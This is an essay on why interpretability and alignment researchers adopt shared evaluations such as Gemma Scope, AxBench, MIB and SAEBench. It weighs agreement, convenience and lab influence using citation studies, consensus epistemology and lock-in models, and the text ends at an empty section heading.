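# Benchmark adoption in alignment research: agreement, convenience or lab influence

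## What it means for researchers to adopt a shared evaluation

A shared evaluation is a test that separate research groups run on their own methods or models so that readers can compare the results. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has many such tests, and a few appear in paper after paper. Researchers may choose a test because they agree that it measures the right things, because its materials are free, because they expect reviewers to ask for it, or because a few large laboratories promote it. Readers need to know which of these reasons apply before they treat a test's popularity as a sign of its quality.

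One example comes from interpretability, the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Between January 2025 and October 2026, groups at Stanford, Tohoku University, the Technical University of Denmark and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications all ran experiments on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. All four also used Gemma Scope, a free suite of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind.

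A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, in a form that people may be able to read. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the two halves. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *f(x)* in which nearly every entry is zero. A decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by a direction that the network has learned and adds up the results, which gives an approximation *x̂* of the original. Training minimises

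‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry, usually called a feature, stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One released SAE for layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model converts 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features. According to the *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAEs, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05, while removing the activations raises it to 12.44. This SAE therefore keeps most of the information the model uses for prediction, but that does not establish that the features' labels are accurate.

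The four groups hold different views of the tool they share. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, concluded that SAEs are not competitive with simpler methods. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs offer very little beyond what researchers get by reading the model's own components. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, wrote a partial rebuttal of the *AxBench* result. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, mostly left the debate alone and used an SAE to control the tone of a model's text.

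### Model, artifact, task and metric

Two papers can share up to four things: the model they study, the released artifact they use, the task and the metric. A released artifact is a model, a set of trained weights, a dataset or a tool published for others to use; here it is the SAEs. The task is what a method has to do, and the metric is the rule for scoring the result.

*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, uses an earlier definition of a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a community of researchers has "picked up" as a shared framework for comparing methods. On this definition, a dataset and metric become a benchmark only when researchers adopt them, whatever their reasons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), which is about tests of predictive models, adds a public leaderboard to the dataset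 and metric. Its example is MNIST, in which a model must identify handwritten digits and is scored on accuracy.

By this standard Gemma Scope is not a benchmark at all. AxBench is one. Its makers took descriptions of concepts from Gemma Scope's feature lists, 500 for each of four places in the Gemma models, and had a language model write the test material. One task is to detect from the activations whether a text contains the concept. The other is steering, i.e. changing the activations while the model writes so that the concept appears in its answer. A second use of a language model, as judge, gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (*c*), for relevance to the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*), and the score is the harmonic mean:

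3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. This scoring rule reflects a definite view of what good steering is, and a researcher can download Gemma Scope without sharing that view.

Two further papers from autumn 2026, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, also use Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope.

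| Paper | Gemma 2 model | Gemma Scope SAEs | Task | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2B and 9B | Layers 10 and 20; layers 20 and 31 | Detect concepts; steer towards them | For steering, harmonic mean of three ratings |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 9B | Layers 17 and 32 | Steer towards concepts | The same harmonic mean |
| *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* | 9B | Layers 20 and 31 | Steering, with its own task design | "Congruence" score, given a minimum score for format |
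| Chen and colleagues | 2B | Layer 12 | Continue negative openings in a positive tone | Share of positive continuations; fluency |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | 2B | Layer 12 | Sort texts using a few features, 113 tasks | Mean accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | 2B and 9B, among others | All layers | The SAEBench suite of tests | Eight separate scores |

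*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses the same model, layer and suite of SAEs as Chen and colleagues, but the two studies have nothing else in common. Chen and colleagues report that the share of positive continuations rose from 41% to 74%, and none of the accuracies in the other paper is comparable to that result.

The steering papers reached very different results with the same materials. Wu and colleagues found that prompting, i.e. telling the model what to write about, beat every other steering method. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* uses the same model at the same two layers, but its SAE method scored higher than prompting in five of seven settings. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and the scores differ. A reader who knows only that a paper used Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope therefore knows little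 about what it tested.

Researchers can agree on all four and still disagree. Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's scoring but labelled the features with the help of tagged forum posts and tuned the intervention's strength separately for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still trailed prompting. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a general reason for such disagreements, which is that a score supports a wider conclusion only with extra assumptions, such as that the test cases represent the problem people care about. Two researchers who accept the same score may not share those assumptions.

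Even "the same artifact" can be imprecise, since the suite has several SAEs for a given layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studies Gemma Scope 2, the successor suite that Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models. The paper uses SAEs with 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20 are active at a time. Google's instructions in *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* generally recommend SAEs with about 64,000 or 256,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active.

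### How observers measure adoption

Strictly speaking, a benchmark or artifact is adopted when people other than its creators use it in their experiments. Checking this requires reading the experiments, so most observers count something that is easier to measure.

Researchers usually count citations as a substitute for measuring use directly, but citations overstate use. Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021), in *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, read the papers that cite datasets from a software-engineering conference and checked whether those papers had used the data. Many had not, and these "weak" citations usually just mention a dataset as an example. Other studies had used only 65% of the datasets. A considerable number of the citations that did reflect use came from the teams that had made the datasets, so they don't show adoption by others. For AI, the best figure comes from Ratul,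 Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, who had a language model label citations in papers from 15 leading venues. Roughly one in four pointed to a baseline, benchmark, dataset or method on which the citing paper depended. The figure is imprecise, since human annotators agreed only moderately on the same question. It also covers citations of every sort of work, so papers that introduce benchmarks may do better than the average. Researchers still use citations because they are easy to collect. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, relies on them while acknowledging that a paper may cite a dataset without using it.

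A citation count also doesn't show what the citing authors thought of the work. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) sorts citations by function and finds that most only give background. It doesn't classify them as approving or disapproving, partly because earlier research had shown that openly negative citations are rare. A low number of negative citations is therefore weak evidence that researchers are satisfied with the work they cite.

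GitHub stars, which users give to projects with one click, are even weaker evidence of adoption. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) traces a surge of fake stars in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived malware, but among the rest, AI and language-model projects were some of the main beneficiaries. This is a reason not to rank interpretability tools by stars, though not a reason to suspect any particular tool.

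Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a release. Hugging Face, which hosts the Gemma Scope weights, explains in *Models Download Stats* that it counts every request for certain marker files as a download, including requests that check a file without fetching it. Its ordinary figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, so a script that checks for the file each time it runs can inflate the count. The count can also be too low, because one person may fetch the weights once for a whole laboratory. The landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* holds no weights and displays no download figure, so readers can't use it to gauge the suite's popularity.

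Reading the experiments, as Kotti and colleagues did, is slow but much better. Even so, a tally of uses gives equal weight to papers that rely on Gemma to different degrees. Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, with an SAE they trained themselves in about 30 hours, and used Gemma only in a side experiment. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* uses Gemma only to check results from a Llama model. Each of these papers counts as much in the tally as AxBench, whose concept lists come from Gemma Scope.

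### Using, endorsing and criticising

Researchers can use an evaluation, meaning they run it and report the result, without endorsing it as a good measure of something important. Use is far more visible in papers than endorsement, and some researchers use an evaluation or an artifact precisely because they doubt it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features. The only reason it gives for focusing on Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope is "following previous work", a remark that appears in its list of limitations. It doesn't claim they were the best choice. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* is a clearer case of use without endorsement. It deliberately uses standard released models, SAEs and labels in order to audit what practitioners actually use. The popularity of these materials was the whole reason for choosing them, and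 would have been the same reason if the researchers had thought them poor.

Ye and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They evaluated SAEs on SAEBench to question the advantage of SAEs, and they limited their conclusion to what "the current evaluation scheme" can reveal. They found two of the benchmark's scores highly unstable and advised treating them as supplementary, but still reported them. A count of papers that use SAEBench would treat theirs the same as one by researchers who trust every score.

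### How far shared standards exist

Researchers may use the same evaluation without sharing a standard. If they did share one, the people who know the field best should be able to name it. But when Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, they published their scores with a warning that there was no consensus on what counts as a reliable metric for the quality of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

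More than two years later, little had changed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms), Barez, Wu and colleagues report that the field lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. Different methods have incompatible metrics. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and how few features they need, circuits (the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour) by whether they reproduce the behaviour, and steering vectors by how much the output changes. Yet researchers use all three to steer models. Barez, Wu and colleagues also criticise the use of hand-picked examples and the lack of comparisons with simple baselines.

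The survey names several benchmarks, including AxBench, MIB, RAVEL and SAEBench. It also proposes five dimensions for judging a method, among them stability across random seeds and usefulness to human readers, but describes turning these into shared benchmarks as an open problem. This is the view of 27 authors, not a poll of the field, and some groups may still agree on a benchmark, such as those content with AxBench's scoring. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has converged on a test. The groups in the opening case converged on a model and a set of SAEs, which is a different and more limited kind of agreement.

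### Four explanations

Why, then, do researchers keep choosing the same evaluations? There are four candidates:

- The agreement explanation: researchers use an evaluation because they independently judge that it measures something important well.
- The convenience explanation: researchers use it because it is cheaper or easier to run than the alternatives.
- The reviewer explanation: researchers use it because they expect reviewers to ask for it.
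- The lab-influence explanation: researchers use it because a few powerful laboratories promote, fund or reward it.

These reasons can all apply at once, even to a single paper. A doctoral student might run AxBench because the SAEs are already online, expect a reviewer to want the comparison, and also think the score is fair. The reasons can also accumulate over time, as when one group's shortcut becomes part of a test that later groups adopt on its merits. Jørgensen and Hansen point to something like this in AxBench, which based its verdict on SAEs that Neuronpedia had already annotated and that were less sparse than others in the suite.

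## The view that adoption reflects agreement

The simplest argument for the agreement explanation is that a test becomes a standard only if other researchers choose it over the alternatives, spend time running it and defend the results in their own papers. They have little reason to do this if they think the comparison is meaningless.

Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003), in *Using Benchmarking to Advance Research*, turned this idea into a theory. They worked in software engineering and had noticed that rapid technical progress and community building often accompany the wide use of a benchmark. In *Benchmarking*, a talk on the same theory, Sim divides a benchmark into three parts: a comparison that motivates it, a sample of tasks and a set of performance measures. A single laboratory's evaluation may be a starting point, but it doesn't count as a benchmark unless a community accepts it as a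 standard.

On this theory, a field needs some agreement before it can build a benchmark. Its members must have produced several competing approaches, see themselves as one community, be used to working together and have a tradition of comparing results, often on shared examples. Building the benchmark then creates more agreement, because people have to settle which tasks are representative and what counts as doing well. Sim calls these choices a statement of values. The discussions take years, and Sim warns that they tend to be emotional.

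Sim took the underlying idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of facts, methods and unwritten rules. A paradigm includes exemplars, which are solved problems that the community accepts as models for solving others. According to *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of how social network science emerged, exemplars guide researchers implicitly and by analogy, unlike explicit rules of method. In Sim's view, a benchmark plays a similar role by turning an abstract paradigm into a concrete guide to action.

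This helps defenders of the agreement explanation account for why papers rarely argue for the evaluations they use. One steering paper, for example, gave "following previous work" as its only reason for using Gemma Scope. This can look like habit, but physicists don't defend their textbook problems either, and nobody takes this as a sign of doubt. However, readers can't tell tacit agreement from unthinking habit by reading the papers.

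### What researchers could be agreeing about

Researchers who agree on a benchmark may agree that the problem it targets matters, that it measures the problem validly, that it is the best test available, or only that the field needs a common test. For example, a researcher who thinks every existing test is poor can still want everyone to use the same one so that results are comparable.

Only agreement that a benchmark is valid would justify taking a high score at face value, and validity depends on how the benchmark is used. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for the real world. A researcher might therefore trust AxBench for choosing between two steering methods without treating a high score as proof that either is safe to rely on. The results table would look the same if the researcher did treat the score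 as proof.

### When consensus indicates knowledge

Even if researchers agree that a test is valid, they could be wrong. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) asks when people who can't check a claim themselves may infer from a consensus that it is probably true. Miller answers that they may do so only when knowledge is the best explanation of the consensus.

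An outsider therefore has to rule out luck and what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which people keep reaching false conclusions because of a shared bias or misleading evidence. Some groups also form a consensus for practical ends, whether or not the view is true. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe levels, partly because they feared physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject.

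Miller also treats scientific consensus as a kind of acceptance rather than belief. Scientists accept a claim when they take it for granted in their work, and they may do that because a theory is easy to work with. Running a benchmark is acceptance in this sense, so convenience can play a part even where researchers seem to agree.

Miller sets three conditions, and a consensus can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

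- **Social calibration.** The parties must share standards of evidence, formalism and a basic picture of what they study. They may interpret these differently. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means but use the same mathematics, and Miller limits their consensus to the empirical content which that mathematics expresses. Users of a benchmark share a dataset and a formula, so they can agree that one method outscored another. The formula doesn't settle whether the score reflects any understanding of the model.
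- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several kinds of evidence must seem to support the consensus. For a benchmark, this would mean that its rankings match those from other tests, from artificial models whose workings researchers already know, and from practical use. A thousand papers that report AxBench scores would not help, because they all rely on the same test.
- **Social diversity.** The parties must differ in background and interests. Miller imagines that many kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies then turn out to have funded them all. The evidence seemed varied, but it had a common source. A benchmark would need users with different employers, funders and methods, including some whose own methods do badly on it.

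Diversity is not enough by itself, as a dispute that Miller reviews makes clear. Miriam Solomon had argued that scientists often reach a consensus because unrelated motives happen to point the same way. Aviezer Tucker thought this unlikely in a large and varied group. On Tucker's reading, Solomon needs the following to be true:

P(C|B₁) × P(C|B₂) × … × P(C|Bₙ) > P(C|K)

Here *C* is the consensus, *K* is shared knowledge and each *B* is the bias of one subgroup. With many subgroups, the product on the left becomes tiny.

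Miller replies that the product gives the chance of unanimity, which a real consensus doesn't require. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of holding a view, the chance that all of them hold it is about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Different biases can also favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from treating ulcers as a chronic illness.

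The ulcer case is a reason to be wary of inferring agreement from adoption. Free materials, reviewers' expectations and a laboratory's prestige are also separate influences that can all favour the same benchmark.

### MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fits Sim's theory better than most tests in the field. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) wanted it to set lasting standards for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a given behavior, and they call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

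Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four main tasks because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively. One is simple arithmetic. In the other, indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave an apple to someone, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. Sim would call a task reused this often a possible "proto-benchmark". They chose the other two, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects and school science questions, because the field had hardly studied them. Repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that work only on those tasks. The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

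MIB has two tracks. The circuit track tests how well a method finds the circuit behind a behaviour. The basic quantity is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The function *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the answer that would be right for an altered input. *N* is the full network, *C* is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A circuit that recovers none of the preference scores 0, and one that recovers all of it scores 1.

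Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including harmful ones. MIB has a separate metric for each goal:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

In both, *k* is the share of the network's connections that the circuit may include, so a method has to do well at many circuit sizes. A higher CPR is better, and the ideal CMD is 0. If a circuit's output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, *f* rises above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. These definitions are progress on Miller's calibration condition, because two researchers who report CPR now mean the same thing.

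The causal variable track tests whether a method can find a specific concept inside the model. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the features that supposedly store the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If those features do store it, the model should output 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

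The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its features using the target variable as a guide. The other methods took existing units, either the model's neurons or SAE features, and learned which to swap. The table gives average scores across layers for Gemma 2, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. The city facts come from RAVEL, an older benchmark that Mueller and colleagues included in this track.

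| Method | Science questions: position of the answer | Colour questions: position of the answer | City facts: country |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 77 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 63 | 53 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 51 | 49 |
| Every neuron at once | 43 | 44 | 49 |

SAE features were no better than neurons, and here they were worse. On the carrying task, every method performed at chance with Gemma 2, perhaps because the model doesn't represent a carry. Mueller and colleagues point out that the SAE result fits AxBench, in which SAEs also did worse than simple methods. Two tests with different tasks and metrics thus gave similar results, which is some of the consilience that Miller asks for, although both relied on Gemma Scope for their Gemma results.

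MIB's 23 authors are a varied group. They come from twelve institutions, including Boston University, the Technion and Stanford, and none lists a frontier lab as an employer, though OpenAI and Google were among the funders. But Miller's condition applies to everyone who joins a consensus, so who adopted MIB matters more than who made it.

The clearest record of MIB's use is a competition at a 2025 workshop, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Four teams entered ten methods. One team included four of MIB's creators, two of whom also helped to organise the competition. Two other teams had eight members in common. That leaves about two groups independent of MIB's creators and of each other. The competition undercounts MIB's use, since researchers can run the benchmark without entering, but so few independent groups are thin evidence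 of a community's judgement.

The organisers also had reservations about what a high score means. The entries that improved on DAS used non-linear transformations, and Arad and colleagues warn that such methods are flexible enough to find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't contain. A team could therefore top the leaderboard without discovering anything about the model. The organisers wanted a common test and worked hard to promote one, but they doubted that success on part of it was sufficient proof of such a discovery.

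### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) make a cautious case for a common test in *SAEBench*. They argue that researchers judged new SAE designs mainly by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features, although gains on that measure don't reliably make an SAE more useful. They thought no single ideal metric existed, so SAEBench has eight, which cover reconstruction, interpretability, the detection of concepts and the separation of unrelated concepts.

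They had good reason to think the suite was useful. When they tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, the Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on the traditional metrics but much better at separating concepts. Researchers who relied on the traditional metrics would have missed this advantage, though it matters only if the newer metrics are sound.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAEBench co-author David Chanin (2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard but advises against using two of its metrics. One, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), measures whether removing the SAE features linked to one concept harms only the classifier for that concept. The other, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), measures whether removing the features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, makes the classifier more accurate.

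Chanin first scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the standard deviation of the TPP score was 23% of its mean. Chanin then scored SAEs at different points in training. With 500 features removed, both the TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Finally, Chanin tested SCR on artificial data in which the correct features were known, and it gave better SAEs lower scores when many features were removed.

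The other metrics did better, but not well enough for most purposes. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the metrics' rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.44. For four similar SAEs, the correlation was 0.08, so the rankings were almost independent. By Miller's standard, the evidence converges only for large differences, but most papers on SAE design report small ones.

SAEBench had become the standard before Chanin's audit, so its early users can't have known that all its metrics worked. They may still have read the definitions and sincerely judged them valid. If so, agreement would explain why they used SAEBench, even though two of its metrics were bad. Not everyone considered the matter settled, since another SAE benchmark, *CE-Bench* (2025), appeared about six months after SAEBench.

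### Benchmarks as a substitute for agreement

A serious objection to Sim's theory, drawn from the history of AI, is that a field may turn to benchmarks because its members cannot agree. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct that history from interviews, archives and computational analysis. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, government funders gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight. Researchers judged one another's work through peer review and theoretical debate, but they split into hostile camps, their projects fell short of the early promises, and funders cut their support.

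The US government then used benchmarks to push the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. These benchmarks scored a method only on its predictive accuracy on an example dataset. Rival camps could therefore compare scores without settling their disputes about theory or about which qualities a good explanation should have. On this account, researchers adopted benchmarks because funders wanted a way around the disagreement.

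Parts of this story fit interpretability, where Barez and colleagues found no widely accepted standards. Mueller and colleagues say that researchers still dispute what the basic units of analysis should be, and they designed MIB's causal variable track to accept almost any answer. Two groups can therefore compete on MIB while disagreeing about what a feature is. Pressure from funders is harder to find, since interpretability researchers built both MIB and SAEBench. But researchers can also use their own benchmark to work around a disagreement, and an observer could then infer little from its popularity about whether they had resolved it.

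### Whether agreement can come later

Defenders of the agreement explanation can reply that shared testing eventually produces agreement. Sim holds that knowledge and consensus advance together, and that the benefits of a benchmark come more from making it than from the finished test. Sim also quotes the computer scientist Raj Reddy on speech recognition, where groups tested competing models on common databases and successful ideas spread to other systems within months. Koch and Peterson also accept that benchmarks let the field of AI absorb new talent quickly and gave clear signals of progress.

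Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* offers a reason to trust benchmark rankings. Hardt reduces the method to splitting the data in two, letting people do anything they like with the training half, and ranking their models on the test half. Critics object that this invites gaming and overfitting. Hardt replies that the rankings often replicate, so the better model tends to stay ahead on new data even if every score changes. If so, researchers who disagree about what a score means can still agree, on good evidence, about which method is better.

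The defence is weaker for interpretability. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and on many of SAEBench's scores a different variant scored best in each round of training. Stable rankings would not be enough either because, as Chanin notes, an arbitrary but repeatable calculation would also give consistent results. Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so a ranking can't be checked against them the way it can be checked against the correct answers in a test of handwritten digits.

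A benchmark may also create agreement after a field adopts it. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an argument that when one benchmark dominates a field, it favours methods that already suit its quirks. Koch and Peterson describe a similar effect on a larger scale, with deep learning growing at the expense of other approaches to AI. Researchers who thrive in such a field will tend to approve of the benchmark their methods do well on.

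Approval from people whose methods do badly on a test is therefore much better evidence that they think the test is valid. As a small example, Karvonen and colleagues work on SAEs, yet they kept several tasks in SAEBench on which simpler methods beat SAEs.

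## The view that adoption reflects what is cheap and available

Researchers can think highly of a test but never run it because they lack the time, money or computers. The convenience explanation starts from these limits and doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or has misjudged the test. A doctoral student with one graphics card and a deadline in four months acts sensibly by choosing an experiment that the card can run.

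Gemma Scope is a good case to examine, because its makers published figures for the work that they saved everybody else.

### What Gemma Scope contains and what it cost

In 2024 Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and for a few layers of the 27B version. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 including variants that differ only in how many features are active at once. The 400 have more than 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. The licence lets anyone reuse the weights if they credit the source.

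Training the suite took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In the release announcement, Lieberum and colleagues put this at about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia.

Training a single SAE takes far less compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one training step for an SAE with about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds and covered 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). SAEs of this size trained on 8 billion tokens, which takes about two million steps, or roughly a day. A well-equipped university group could manage that. But the activations for those tokens, at one place in one layer of the 9B model, fill about 100 tebibytes, and the disks have to deliver more than a gibibyte per second to keep the chips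 busy. A group that wants to follow a computation through the whole model has to repeat this for dozens of layers.

An outside group also couldn't reproduce the SAEs exactly, however much it spent. They were trained on text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' training data, which Google has not published.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders, which imitate one of the model's computing steps instead of reproducing its activations. Google reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as for the first suite, and training more than a trillion parameters.

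Some of the new tools span several layers at once, and these need especially large amounts of computation and many parameters. According to Google's technical paper, without special measures both grow with the square of the number of layers, because the decoder connects every pair of layers. Going from 2 layers to 20 would therefore multiply both by about 100. Google's engineers wrote code that brought the growth in computation close to linear, but they still had to split the parameters across many devices.

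Even when weights are free, somebody has to load them correctly and work out what the features mean. SAELens, an open-source software library, loads them in a few lines of code. Neuronpedia holds labels and example texts for the features, and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* notes that visitors can explore them without writing any code. These ready-made labels can save researchers a lot of money. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling a model's parts, says that generating and checking descriptions often means paying for many calls to commercial models. The survey names these costs, together with the cost of training SAEs, as a barrier to adoption, particularly at universities.

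Researchers sometimes say outright that computing cost influenced their choice of materials. *CE-Bench*, the SAE benchmark that followed SAEBench, tested 93 SAEs that SAELens and SAEBench had already released, and trained none of its own. The paper says this avoided the computing cost and allowed a fair comparison with SAEBench. The second benefit exists only because other people use the same SAEs.

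### A simple model of the choice

A small model can hold both of these reasons. Suppose that each researcher picks the test with the highest net benefit:

net benefit = *v* − *c* + *bn*

Here *v* is how much the researcher values what the test measures, *c* is the cost of running it, *n* is the number of people who already use it, and *b* is the benefit each of them adds. That benefit could come from comparable results, shared code or readers who already understand the test.

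Suppose test A is worth 10 to a researcher and takes resources worth 8 to use, while test B is worth 6 and takes resources worth 1. If nobody uses either yet, the net benefit is 2 for A and 5 for B, so researchers all pick B even though they all rate A higher. A survey of their opinions would then rank the two tests in the opposite order from a count of their papers.

Researchers choose B in this example because A costs 7 more but is worth only 4 more. An observer who knows the costs and sees everyone using B can conclude that researchers don't rate A more than 7 points above B, but not whether they think A is better, worse or the same. The observer also learns that B is worth at least 1 to its users, which is a very low bar. Researchers who ran A instead would have to value it at 8 or more, and at least 7 points above B. Choosing an expensive test is therefore much stronger evidence of approval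 than choosing a cheap one.

Now let each existing user add 0.1 to B:

| Existing users of B | Net benefit of B | A newcomer prefers A only if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 |

With 50 users, B offers 10. If A then became completely free, it would also offer 10, so the better test would only tie.

The timing of a release also matters. Suppose a laboratory publishes materials that cut the cost of A from 8 to 1, so that A offers 9. Newcomers will start to choose A if B has 30 users at that point and offers 8, but not if B has 50 users and offers 10. Yet if all 50 moved to A together, A would offer the next newcomer 14. Because nobody gains by moving first, a field can keep using a test that every member would be glad to replace.

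The numbers are invented, but the model yields a testable prediction that benchmarks with working code will draw more users than equally good benchmarks without it. In the model, the convenience explanation fails if the alternatives require similar resources and *b* is small, because researchers will then use the test they think is best and adoption will reflect agreement.

### Lock-in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when each adopter of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, an economy can become locked in to a technology that isn't the best available. In such cases, knowing everyone's preferences and costs isn't enough to predict which technology will win, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not reverse the outcome.

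Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) already contained the full model. Half of the adopters naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. At first they all choose their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, even the adopters who naturally prefer the other choose it, and from then on its lead can only grow.

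Suppose half of a field prefers test A by 2 points, the other half prefers test B by 2 points, and each user of a test makes it worth 0.1 points more to newcomers. Once one test leads by more than 20 users, every newcomer will choose it. Starting from zero users, it takes an average of 441 newcomers for one test to get 21 ahead. If each user adds 0.5 points instead, a lead of 5 is enough, which takes an average of only 25 newcomers. In a field as small as interpretability, chance alone is therefore a plausible cause of lock-in only if researchers benefit a lot from using the same test as their colleagues.

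When lock-in happens this way, half the field uses a test it likes less, and the test is popular because of who adopted it early. Arthur warns against explaining such an outcome by the winner's superiority. Arthur also says that lock-in need not occur if the benefit of extra users levels off, because both technologies can then survive. The benefit seems likely to level off for many benchmarks, since a method's inventor gains a lot from having ten earlier results to compare with and not much more from having sixty.

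Economists disagree about how often harmful lock-in happens. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) argues that people use the term for three different things. An early choice can persist and do no harm. It can turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or it can turn out badly when people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but didn't. A policy could have fixed only the third kind. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that claims of this third kind in private markets have no empirical support, and they dispute even the famous story that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard. In markets, the owner of a better product can profit by helping customers switch.

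That reply is weaker for benchmarks. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about choices outside markets, and the maker of a better benchmark usually has nothing to sell. Their distinctions are still useful. Using all of SAEBench's metrics before Chanin's audit was at worst an honest mistake. Researchers who keep reporting the two faulty scores after the audit just because earlier papers did would be making an avoidable mistake, since dropping two of eight scores takes almost no effort.

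### Do-able problems

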